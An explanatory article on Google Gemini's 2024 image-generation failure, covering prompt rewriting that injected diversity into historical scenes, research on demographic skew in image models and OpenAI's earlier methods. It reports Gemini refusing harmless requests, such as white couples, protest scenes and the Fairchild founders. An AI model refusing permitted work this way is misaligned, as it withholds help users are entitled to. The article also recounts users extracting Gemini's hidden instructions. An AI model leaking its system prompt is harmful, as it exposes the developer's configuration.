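# Google Gemini's 2024 image generation failure as an unforeseen side effect of tuning

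## What Gemini did in February 2024 and how Google responded

Gemini is Google's AI chatbot, which was called Bard until February 2024. Google added image generation at the start of that month, and within three weeks users had found that Gemini repeatedly drew historical groups that were almost entirely white, or entirely male, as people of many races and both sexes. It also refused some harmless requests. Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February and did not restore it until late August. Google executives attributed the problem to tuning, a loose term for adjustments made to a product after a model's main training. Google had tuned the feature to correct a real weakness of image generators, but the correction also changed pictures that did not need it.

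In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, an article published by the technology site The Verge on 21 February, Robertson described asking Gemini for a picture of a US senator from the 1800s. Gemini introduced its results as "diverse" and showed what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man. The first woman to serve in the Senate, in 1922, was white. The request did not specify race or sex, but its date largely determined what a correct picture could look like. The fault was inconsistent even for one reporter, as Gemini answered Robertson's request for "the Founding Fathers" with group portraits of almost exclusively white men.

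### From launch to pause

Google introduced image generation on 1 February, the date on its announcement *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). In a companion announcement, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, Google said it had done extensive red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail.

The complaints started on the social network X, where Debarghya Das, a former Google engineer, posted screenshots of Gemini's answers to requests for women from particular countries. Most of the women shown were not white, and Das joked about how hard it was to make Gemini admit that white people exist. On 20 February Das added a caution that much of the later coverage omitted. The Daily Dot's *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence …* (2024) quotes Das as writing "Your mileage may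 vary!" Das wrote that the outputs were probabilistic and that Google was probably running experiments all the time. By the morning of 21 February, larger accounts, many of them on the American right, were asking Gemini for images of Vikings, popes and the Founding Fathers and posting the results.

In its first statement, that afternoon, Google acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions". It defended the wide range of people in Gemini's pictures as "generally a good thing" but conceded that it was "missing the mark here". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes a post by Jack Krawczyk, who led the product. Krawczyk wrote that Google would keep reflecting its worldwide users in response to open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog. Historical contexts, he wrote, had "more nuance to them", and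 Google would "further tune to accommodate that". On 22 February the company stopped Gemini from producing any images of people and promised an improved version soon.

Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational", according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), and the New York Post put the story on its cover. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by up to 4.4% on Monday 26 February, a loss of more than $70 billion according to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. Reported losses of $90 billion or more cover several days. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout as CEO does damage …* put the fall since the pause at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, compared with 0.3% for the S&P 500, but that total includes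 the effect of anything else that moved the shares that week.

### What Gemini produced, and who confirmed it

The reported outputs were of three kinds: pictures that put the wrong people in a historical setting, pictures that contradicted the user's explicit instructions, and refusals. Users' screenshots are the only evidence for some of them. The AP could not verify which prompts produced the images that drew the most attention, so reporters' own tests are stronger evidence.

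The German soldiers became the best-known of the historical errors. Gemini refused a user's request for a German soldier in 1943, but when he asked for a "German Solidier", it returned several people of colour in German uniform. He exchanged messages with The New York Times but would not give his full name. His account alone would be weak evidence, but a colleague of Robertson's got a similar result from Gemini's mobile app, which drew what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. CNN's *Google halts AI tool's ability to produce images of people after backlash* (Thorbecke and Duffy, 2024) reported a test in which a request for a pope produced a man and a woman, neither of them white. The evidence for the Founding Fathers is less consistent. Screenshots showed them as people of colour, but Robertson got white men and The Daily Dot got several white men and one man of colour.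 For physicists and people born in nineteenth-century Scotland, the only evidence is screenshots.

Requests for "an American woman" or "a Swedish woman", which started the controversy, differ from these. Both countries have women of many backgrounds, so no single set of pictures is the right one. As Robertson pointed out, the difficulty is representing a varied population in a handful of invented portraits.

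Evidence that Gemini overrode explicit requests is scarcer. In the clearest case, CNN asked for a "white farmer in the South", and Gemini offered farmers "representing a variety of genders and ethnicities". The request specified race, so Gemini could not have been filling in a missing detail. Axios also mentioned complaints that Gemini drew gay couples for people who had asked for straight ones, but it described no test of its own. The same day as the farmer request, CNN asked for "an Irish grandma in a pub in Dublin" and got elderly white women with beer and soda bread. One trial of each request proves little, but a national setting evidently could affect the race of the people Gemini drew on a day when the word "white" did not.

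The refusals are the hardest of the three to sort out. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity in …* (2024) described a template that users had passed around, a "glamour shot" of a couple with the ethnicity left blank. Gemini drew the couple when the blank held "Chinese", "Jewish" or "South African" and refused when it held "white", citing the risk of stereotypes. Those results come from users. Reporters' own tests gave a more mixed picture:

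- The Daily Dot asked for a white person and for a Black person, and Gemini declined both.
- Fox News Digital also had both requests refused, according to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures, achievements of …*, but Gemini then offered to show images celebrating the achievements of Black people. It did the same on request for Native Americans and Asians, and was "hesitant" when the reporters asked about white people.
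- The AP asked for images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square, and Gemini declined all of them.

The Fox test shows unequal treatment, but perhaps not in image generation. The pictures of Black achievement were of Barack Obama, Maya Angelou and other well-known people, and Google had installed filters to keep Gemini from generating images of named people. The pictures were probably existing photographs, in which case the inequality was in what the chatbot offered to show. The AP's test has a different weakness. It took place on 23 February, a day after Google had switched off images of people, and a picture of a protest needs people in it. However, one of Gemini's responses gave avoiding the "trivialization of sensitive topics" as the reason, which suggests that the pause was not the only cause.

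Google admitted the historical errors and the refusals in general terms but never confirmed a particular image. The reporters' tests show that each of the three faults occurred, though nobody ran a prompt enough times to tell how often.

### The parts of the system and the meaning of "tuning"

In Gemini, a large language model, trained to predict and write text, carried on the conversation with the user, and a separate text-to-image model, Imagen 2, turned written descriptions into pictures. Imagen 2 was a diffusion model, which means it started from random visual noise and removed it in steps, guided by the description, until a picture remained. It learned how words relate to pictures from a large collection of images paired with descriptions.

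The language model expanded the user's request before passing it to Imagen 2, because people type short requests and image models do better with long ones. Users did not normally see this step, which is usually called prompt rewriting. The Guardian's *‘We definitely messed up’* (2024) explained it and printed what may be the hidden instruction that governed it. If someone asked for a person walking a dog, the language model might write four descriptions, each giving the walker a different age, sex and ethnicity, and Imagen 2 would draw each one. Google also added filters meant to stop violent or sexual pictures and pictures of named people.

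An error in a picture can therefore come from the language model or the image model. If the language model writes "a Native American woman serving as a US senator in the 1800s", an image model that follows the description will draw that. The language model presumably also wrote Gemini's caption promising farmers of various ethnicities, which suggests that the variety was already in the description before Imagen 2 drew anything. Refusals can likewise come from the language model or from a filter that blocks the request. A filter that looks for certain words could explain the result of the prompt that misspelled "soldier", but so could ordinary variation between attempts.

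"Tuning" is similarly vague. It can mean training a model further on chosen examples, usually called fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. It can also mean editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or it can mean making the filters stricter. These are very different explanations for Gemini's behavior. Further training leaves a model with a tendency that may show up in situations the developer never considered, while an instruction affects the model only as long as it remains in the prompt.

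Press accounts conflated different meanings of "tuning". NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reported that Google had blamed a "fine-tuning" error, but the company's explanation used only the word "tuned". Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, wrote of technical errors in fine-tuning and, in the next sentence, placed the problem in software guardrails on top of the model, which is strictly a separate diagnosis.

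### Google's explanation

Google's fullest account came on 23 February from Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran its search business. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) began by explaining that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known traps, such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people, and had wanted it to work well for users all over the world. He added that someone who asks for football players "may want to receive a range of people", but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical or cultural context, should get what the request describes.

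Raghavan then named two things that went wrong:

1. The tuning meant to vary the people in Gemini's pictures "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
2. "Over time, the model became way more cautious than we intended", so that it turned some prompts down altogether, "wrongly interpreting some very anodyne prompts as sensitive".

The first led Gemini to "overcompensate", and the second made it "over-conservative". Raghavan added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group.

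The first cause explains both the senators and the white farmer, since a date or a stated race in a prompt is a reason not to show a range of people. The second explains the refusals. In Raghavan's account, the first was a rule that Google applied deliberately but too widely, while the second was a drift that nobody chose. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said much the same about the first on 26 February, when he described a "well-intended feature" that had been applied "too bluntly". Raghavan's outline is credible and he was in a position to know, but he did not say what caused the drift, over what period it happened, or whether "the model" meant the language model, Imagen 2 or the whole product. His post also gave no figures and no example of a wrong picture.

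Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on the evening of 27 February. In the memo, which Albergotti published in full and Google confirmed, he called the responses "completely unacceptable" and said they had "shown bias". He promised changes to the company's structure and product guidelines, a better launch process, and stronger evaluations and red-teaming. He addressed text as well as images because users had by then circulated written answers that a fault in image generation could not explain, in which Gemini would not say whether Musk or Hitler had done more harm to society.

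Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was blunter at an event for programmers in San Francisco on 2 March. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he said, blaming mostly a lack of thorough testing. He added that Google had not fully understood why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. The Guardian took this as an admission that the pictures still puzzled Google. The longer account in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on …* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) suggests that he was talking about more than the pictures, since he went on to say that any text model, including those of Google's competitors, would produce some strange and far-left answers if people tested it deeply enough. He said that anyone who had tried Gemini in the past week should have found it "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. Gemini still could not generate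 images of people, so users could not check that figure against the kind of pictures that had caused the trouble.

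## Why image generators were adjusted to show more varied people

Google wanted to show a range of people because of a fault in image generators that researchers had measured repeatedly since 2022. When a request doesn't specify race or sex, an image generator draws much the same kind of person each time, and which kind depends on the words in the request. For example, software developers come out white and male, while housekeepers come out female and darker-skinned.

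### How a model acquires a default person

A text-to-image model tends to reproduce the proportions in its training data, which consists mostly of captioned pictures from the web. If most pictures with "CEO" in the caption show men, the model will mostly draw men when asked for a CEO.

Captions are another source of bias, because people tend to mention race or sex only when it departs from what they regard as normal. A photograph of a white man may just be captioned "a person". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) cites work by Wolfe and Caliskan on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and that the image generator Stable Diffusion relies on. They found that CLIP tended to match white and male faces with the plain label "person", and other faces with labels that specified race or sex.

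Even a developer's attempt to clean up the data can make the skew worse. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image model DALL-E 2, and tested the filter by training one smaller model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* calls this an "unexpected side-effect". The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, perhaps because the web has more sexualised pictures of women, or because the filter itself was biased. OpenAI largely corrected the filter's effect by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of picture it had removed too often, but the original skew remained.

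The way a model generates pictures can then exaggerate what it has learned. Most diffusion models use a technique called guidance, which pushes each picture towards a closer match with the request. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the standard formula:

$$p^w(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ is the request. The term $p(x)$ is how likely the picture is without a request, $p(y \mid x)$ is how well the request fits the picture, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. At $w = 1$ the model follows the proportions it learned. Developers usually set $w$ higher because the pictures then look better and match the request more closely.

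Suppose, as an invented example, that a model draws men and women equally often when given no request, but that 70% of its pictures of "a lawyer" show men at $w = 1$. The odds of a man are then 7 to 3, and they come entirely from how well the word fits. Raising $w$ to 3 cubes those odds to about 12.7 to 1, so 93% of the pictures show men. This calculation assumes that every picture of a man fits the word equally well, which is not true of real pictures.

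Guidance amplifies an association between a word and a group, but it does not automatically favour the majority. Kim and colleagues proved that if the request fits both groups equally well, the target proportions stay the same however strong the guidance is. Guidance also reduces variety more generally. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), it suppresses the less common kinds of picture early in the process and makes the remaining ones more alike towards the end.

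It is hard to tell how much of a product's skew comes from the data and how much from sampling. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) points out that the starting level of bias is hard to estimate even for LAION-5B, the large collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, because web captions are worded differently from users' requests.

### How large the skew was, and is

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using prompts that began "a photo of the face of". They classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States, and all of the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as female. The exact percentages may be imprecise because the researchers classified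 the faces with CLIP, a component of the model they were testing, and used only three racial categories.

One of their comparisons suggests that a model doesn't simply exaggerate majorities. In the American workforce, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, yet Stable Diffusion drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. The model had apparently learned to associate whiteness with prestige. A correction that pushes every request in the same direction would therefore be wrong for some requests, even if none of them were historical.

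*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) was far broader, covering 146 occupations and three systems (two versions of Stable Diffusion, and DALL-E 2). To avoid assigning a race to invented people, the researchers generated 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that named an ethnicity or a sex, sorted these into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and checked which clusters the pictures of workers fell into. About 40% fell into a single cluster, made up largely of pictures from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified sex. The researchers also ran the pictures through captioning software. Among captions that mentioned a sex, women accounted for 38% with the older Stable Diffusion and 20% with DALL-E 2, while women made up an average of 47% of the actual workers in these occupations.

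The skew persists in newer models. In early 2026 Balestri tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four neutral descriptions, such as "a person, photorealistic", generating 400 pictures per description with each model. Software classified 95.9% of the people in Google's pictures as white, and 96.9% in OpenAI's. It classified no one in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black. Women made up 94% of the people in Google's pictures, while men made up 71% in OpenAI's, although OpenAI's model produced mostly women for the prompt "someone".

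Balestri used the companies' programming interfaces, so a consumer app that rewrites its users' requests might give different results. The racial labels are also rough. Their percentages were nearly identical for the two companies, although skin in Google's pictures was darker and more varied on average than in OpenAI's.

Newer image generators are not reliably less biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found men in 76.4% of 8,000 pictures, with one later version more skewed than an earlier one. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used an AI model to score pictures from 1,831 neutral prompts for stereotyping, on a scale from 0 to 5. All four generators averaged above 3. GPT Image 2 had the highest average, 3.49, even though it followed its prompts most faithfully, matching them in 99.6% of its pictures, which shows that a model can follow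 a prompt closely and still fill in unspecified details with stereotypes.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can try to correct the skew at four points. The timings below are rough estimates.

| Point of intervention | Main cost | Time to make a change | Ability to use context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | New pictures or a new weighting of old ones, then retraining | Months | Good, if the data show who appears in which setting |
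| Model weights | Further training and retesting | Days to weeks | Limited by the range of training examples |
| Prompt | Writing and testing an instruction | Minutes to days | Potentially good with a language model; poor if a program adds fixed words |
| Selection among outputs | Extra pictures for every request, and software to sort them | Days | Poor, unless something else decides what each request calls for |

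Better data would address the cause most directly, but it is expensive. Adobe paid photographers to shoot thousands of pictures for its Firefly image generator, according to Platformer's February 2024 article *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. OpenAI called correcting the biases of existing data "a difficult sociotechnical task" and left it for later work.

Changing the weights takes fewer resources than training a new model from scratch, and it leaves the user's request unchanged. The results can be fragile, though. Kim and colleagues found that in a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had retrained to draw balanced groups, the balance drifted when they changed the guidance strength.

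Selection fails when the system rarely draws varied people, which is when it is most needed. If only one in a hundred pictures of a software developer shows someone who is not white, the system has to draw about a hundred pictures, on average, to find one.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change because doing so requires no retraining and no surplus pictures. In a product like Gemini or ChatGPT, a language model already rewrites requests to get better pictures, so a developer who wants more varied people can add a few sentences to its instructions, see the effect almost at once, and remove them if they do harm. The language model also contains a good deal of information about the world, including what popes and eighteenth-century politicians looked like, so in principle this method is one of the most sensitive to context. But the model has to use that information, and somebody has to check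 that it does so across a huge variety of requests. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was "solvable but it will be a lot of work", and that Google's staff had probably not had the resources to do it in the time available.

### OpenAI's two attempts

OpenAI was the first large company to correct the skew in this way. Early users of DALL-E 2 had complained about its stereotypes. According to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race*, a request for a builder produced only men, and a request for a flight attendant produced only women. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a "new technique" to make the people in DALL-E's images reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the technique applied when a prompt described a person without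 specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

OpenAI did not explain the technique at first, but users worked it out within days. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for a stick figure produced the caption "BLACK MALE". The obvious explanation was that OpenAI was adding words to the end of the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and a gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image*, 2022).

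The figure of 12 times is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate or the number of people it asked, and it asked them whether the pictures were diverse, not whether they were accurate. Outside evidence conflicts. Bianchi and colleagues found a range of skin tones when they asked DALL-E for people in various occupations, and credited OpenAI's safeguards, but they showed selected examples and gave no count. Luccioni and colleagues, who began their project in early 2023, after the change, found DALL-E 2 the most skewed of the three systems they tested. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, 22% of workers were Black, but only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's pictures fell into clusters associated with Black people. They used OpenAI's programming interface and could not tell whether the company altered prompts there, which may account for the difference.

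With DALL-E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI had a language model do this job. ChatGPT rewrote requests for the image model, as Gemini later did. In an early trial, the people pictured had been mostly white, young and female. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), explains that the company then tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. The rewriting was again conditional. OpenAI wanted variety where a request left the make-up of a group "under-specified", and ChatGPT was meant to add details only to prompts that were "ungrounded", or lacking in specifics. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) reported that a request for a photo of a typical American usually produced white, Asian and Black people.

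OpenAI also tested how well different set-ups followed its guidelines for rewriting prompts, using scores that are meaningful only relative to one another. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt a second time raised the score to 75.3, and an older model trained specifically for the task reached 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions rather than a higher-scoring method because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex.

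### What developers knew by early 2024

By the time Google launched image generation in Gemini, OpenAI had publicly described several ways that rewriting prompts could go wrong. It warned that automatic changes "may alter the meaning of the prompt", might carry biases of their own and might not suit the user. It admitted that its choice of people might not match the population of "every, or even any" particular culture or region. It had also seen a problem it called over-grounding, where the language model added details that did not belong. In OpenAI's example, the model added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potatoes.

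The potato kings are an odd case of a general mistake. The rewriter added human variety to a scene whose subject already determined who should be in it. The condition OpenAI published for DALL-E 2 had the same gap, because it depended on whether a prompt mentioned race or gender, and a prompt for a US senator from the 1800s mentions neither.

Researchers mainly complained that changes to prompts did too little, which gave developers less reason to worry about overdoing it. Bianchi and colleagues got more varied pictures of software developers by adding "from diverse cultures" to requests, but the phrase did not remove the stereotypes from pictures of "a terrorist". Even "a white poor person" mostly produced people with dark skin. A bad rewrite of a prompt also does less damage when the image model doesn't follow the whole prompt. DALL-E 3 followed descriptions more closely than DALL-E 2 had,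 so a misplaced word was more likely to affect the picture.

OpenAI's warnings did not mention historical scenes. Its tests of demographic bias checked whether the rewriter changed the prompts that needed changing and what mix of people it added. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first standard test of whether added diversity made historical pictures less accurate, in response to users' reports of failures like Gemini's.

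## How rewriting the user's request produced wrong images

Most of the evidence suggests that Gemini's historical errors came from the step where its language model rewrote the user's request. The rewritten requests specified people of different races and sexes even when the subject allowed little variety, and Imagen 2 generated images to match.

### From the request to the picture

When a user asks for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini's language model receives the request along with instructions from Google that the user doesn't see. It writes a description for each picture, filling in details such as the senator's clothes, the room and the light. If the instructions call for varied people, it also gives each senator a race and a sex. Imagen 2 works from the finished description and treats "US senator from the 1800s" and "Native American woman" alike, because nothing in the description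 shows that the user asked for the first and the language model added the second.

OpenAI let users see its rewritten descriptions, so its products show the process most clearly. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) compared requests to DALL-E 3 with the rewritten versions. "Generate a banana" became a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. Slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures made from that request showed some variety of skin tone. When they asked for "rich people" without "a group of", the typical rewrite didn't mention diversity and the pictures generally lacked it.

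They also asked 20 times for "a successful person". All 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man, although none of the rewritten descriptions mentioned race, sex or age. When a description leaves these traits out, the image model draws its default kind of person. The rewriting step therefore has little effect unless it names traits, and in these tests whether it named them depended on a trivial change of wording.

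A word added to describe one person can also change how others in the image look. In its safety report on DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave the example of a concert scene with a male guitarist beside a female violinist whose race the prompt didn't specify. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist looked Asian too, but calling him African did not change her appearance in the same way.

### The evidence for a hidden instruction

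Some users got Gemini to repeat what appeared to be its instructions for this step, and The Guardian printed one such text. About two weeks before Google paused the feature, AI specialist Peter Gostev posted a prompt on LinkedIn that exposed the instructions Gemini used when generating images. According to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, Gostev observed that Google explicitly added different ethnicities when it changed a user's prompt.

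Google did not confirm the instructions, and a language model asked to reveal its instructions can make up something plausible, but there are reasons to think that didn't happen here. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, argued that models are very good at repeating text they have just been given, and knew of no documented case in which a leaked prompt had turned out to be wrong. This evidence is one programmer's experience, mostly with other companies' models. But Willison had also reproduced DALL-E 3's leaked instructions himself, and they contain a rule much like the one Gostev described. The rule begins "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people to include DESCENT and GENDER" and applies to each person in the picture.

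OpenAI qualified its rule by requiring that the choices be "grounded in reality" and that the rewriter preserve the intent of the original prompt and leave the origins of fictional characters alone. But its example of being grounded in reality was that people in one occupation should not all be of the same race or gender, which is sensible for dentists but wrong for a historical group such as medieval popes.

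Words added to a user's request have sometimes appeared in the pictures. In autumn 2023, DALL-E 3 users found garbled versions of the phrase "ethnically ambiguous" written in their images, according to Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection*. This is good evidence that OpenAI's system added such terms, but only indirect evidence about Google's system.

A more telling example is Gemini's reply to a user who asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early computer chip company. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* reproduces the reply, in which Gemini declined to draw them but offered a text description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned neither. Gemini then described eight people of various ethnicities, with a balance of men and women. Fairchild did have eight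 founders, but all of them were white men. The language model apparently had enough information about the company to get the number right, but still described the wrong people. Imagen 2 had no part in this, since the answer was only text.

Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes a test that bypassed Gemini. The reporter used ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, to generate images of people from medieval England, and the results were historically accurate. The article doesn't give the number of images, and ImageFX may have had its own settings, but the test suggests that Imagen 2 could draw a plausible medieval English person when Gemini wasn't writing the description.

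Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, said in a Washington Post story that also ran as Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) that Google might have been adding terms to prompts. She also suggested a different mechanism that could have produced the same pictures. Google might have been generating more pictures than it showed and moving those with darker-skinned people to the front, for example by drawing ten and displaying the top four.

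Ranking is a poor explanation for the historical errors because it can only promote pictures that the image model has already drawn. Suppose that, without added terms, one in every 50 of Imagen 2's pictures of a German soldier in 1943 showed someone who wasn't white. Then 18% of batches of ten would include at least one such picture, and fewer than one batch in a thousand would include three or more. Ranking also can't explain the Fairchild answer. Google might have used both methods, but added terms alone are enough to explain the errors.

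### One mix for every request

The mistake can be stated exactly. Let $a$ stand for a person's traits, such as race and sex, and $c$ for the context, meaning everything the request implies about time, place and role. An accurate picture draws its people from

$$P(a \mid c)$$

which is the distribution of traits among people who fit that context. An image generator with the usual bias draws from a distorted version of it, in which the most common type of person for each word is too common. The correction for Gemini apparently replaced the distorted version with something close to a single fixed distribution, $U(a)$, which does not depend on $c$ at all.

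When a user asks for a person walking a dog, $U(a)$ may be an improvement, because dog walkers vary a great deal and the image model shows too few kinds of them. When a user asks for a senator in the 1800s, the context already determines most of the person's traits. An unconditional rule adds the same amount of variety to every request, whereas a conditional rule would add variety only to the extent that the context leaves those traits open.

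An invented example shows how badly an unconditional rule does. Suppose the rewriter recognises five ethnic groups and two sexes and picks evenly among the ten combinations. The numbers are illustrative, as Google has not published the mix it used. If the right answer is a white man:

- One picture shows a white man one time in ten.
- Four separate pictures include no white man at all 66% of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.656$).
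- Four people are all white men once in 10,000 times ($0.1^4$).

Such a rule normally produces wrong pictures for requests of this kind, even when the prompt is straightforward. Someone who tested the rule only on requests for dog walkers and football players would see no problem.

The even draw treats each picture as independent, but a real rewriter may be told to make the pictures differ from one another. OpenAI's leaked instructions told ChatGPT to write four captions "as diverse as possible", and when Willison asked for a pelican with a monocle, he got a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. If a rewriter gives each of four men a different ethnic group out of five, at most one of them will be white.

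Some of Gemini's reported results fit this pattern well. One viral request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" returned a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* reproduces a request for the King of England that returned two white men, one recognisably Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. Under the even draw, where one image in ten shows a white man, a set of four would include two or more white men only about 5% of the time. White men were therefore probably more common than that in Gemini's actual mix, at least for that request.

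Other results fit the even mix badly. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six requests that didn't mention race, among them an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got white people for each. If Gemini drew four people per request from that mix, at least one would be white 59% of the time, and all six requests would include a white person only about 4% of the time. Group portraits of the Founding Fathers were also mostly white. Engadget's *Why Google's Gemini image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports white men with a single person of colour or woman, much like the results that Robertson and The Daily Dot got.

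One guess is that Gemini drew a single Founding Father differently from a group of them because its rewriter described individuals and groups differently. OpenAI's instructions called for direct terms for each person but allowed "various" or "diverse" for groups of more than three. If Gemini's rewriter did something similar, it would have added a definite label such as "Black man" to a request for a single portrait, but only "a diverse group" to a request for a group portrait. An image model could satisfy the second description with one face that differed from the rest.

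Applying a rule to each person separately also fails when the people in a picture are related. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a developer using DALL-E 3 shared a rewritten prompt for a farm scene with a Hispanic boy, his South Asian mother, his Black father and his white younger brother. The original request hadn't specified a race or a country, and each of these people would be unremarkable alone. But members of a family tend to resemble one another, so the traits of everyone in the picture have to be chosen together.

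### What the right mix would be

Replacing $U(a)$ with $P(a \mid c)$ is difficult because someone has to decide which population the context refers to. Baum and Villasenor gave the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should show the people typical of each city. A request for "a street scene" names no city, so the population could be that of the world, the user's country or the places most common in the training data. McKay reported that Adobe used the location in a user's profile to choose the ethnicities it showed, unless the prompt specified one. This gives an ordinary request a context, but it wouldn't help with a request for a pope, because the user's location is unrelated to who has been pope.

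Some historical prompts also have more than one accurate depiction. The US Senate had two Black members in the nineteenth century, so a Black senator from that period is unusual but not impossible. The Washington Post story noted that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, and that several of the cardinals then considered likely to become pope were Black men from African countries. A female pope is different because the Catholic Church bars women from the office. An accurate generator would show uncommon cases occasionally, not in most pictures.

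Even if most chief executives are men, a developer may reasonably want pictures of "a CEO" to include plenty of women, so that the product doesn't reinforce the pattern. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) separates "objective" queries, which need accuracy, from "subjective" ones, which need diversity, and proves that there is a trade-off between the two goals. For example, if the real split between two groups is 90 to 10, pictures that match it can't also be split evenly. But a system that can distinguish the two kinds of query can favour accuracy for objective queries and diversity for subjective ones, so a developer doesn't have to strike the same balance for every request.

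### How much accuracy the added diversity cost

Wan and colleagues measured how an instruction to add diversity affects images of historical subjects. Google had disabled Gemini's images of people, so they tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case lists a historical event, a class of participants, the groups that took part, and which group was the largest.

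To build the cases, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, propose events and participants from different periods and cultures. They then retrieved Wikipedia passages and had GPT-4o use them to identify the participants' groups. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

For each case, the researchers asked the image models for "faces of the representative people" among the participants, first with no addition and then with each of two diversity prompts. One prompt, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups). The other, from work by Bansal and colleagues, added a clause saying that anyone could have been a participant regardless of skin colour, race or gender. FairFace software then sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders.

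Wan and colleagues scored the pictures in four ways:

1. **Dominant accuracy** measures whether the most common group in the picture was the most common one in reality.
2. **Involved accuracy** measures how many of the possible groups the picture correctly included or correctly left out.
3. **Involved F1** makes the same comparison with a score that balances wrongly added groups against missing ones.
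4. **Diversity divergence** is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in reality, divided by the number of possible groups. Zero is ideal.

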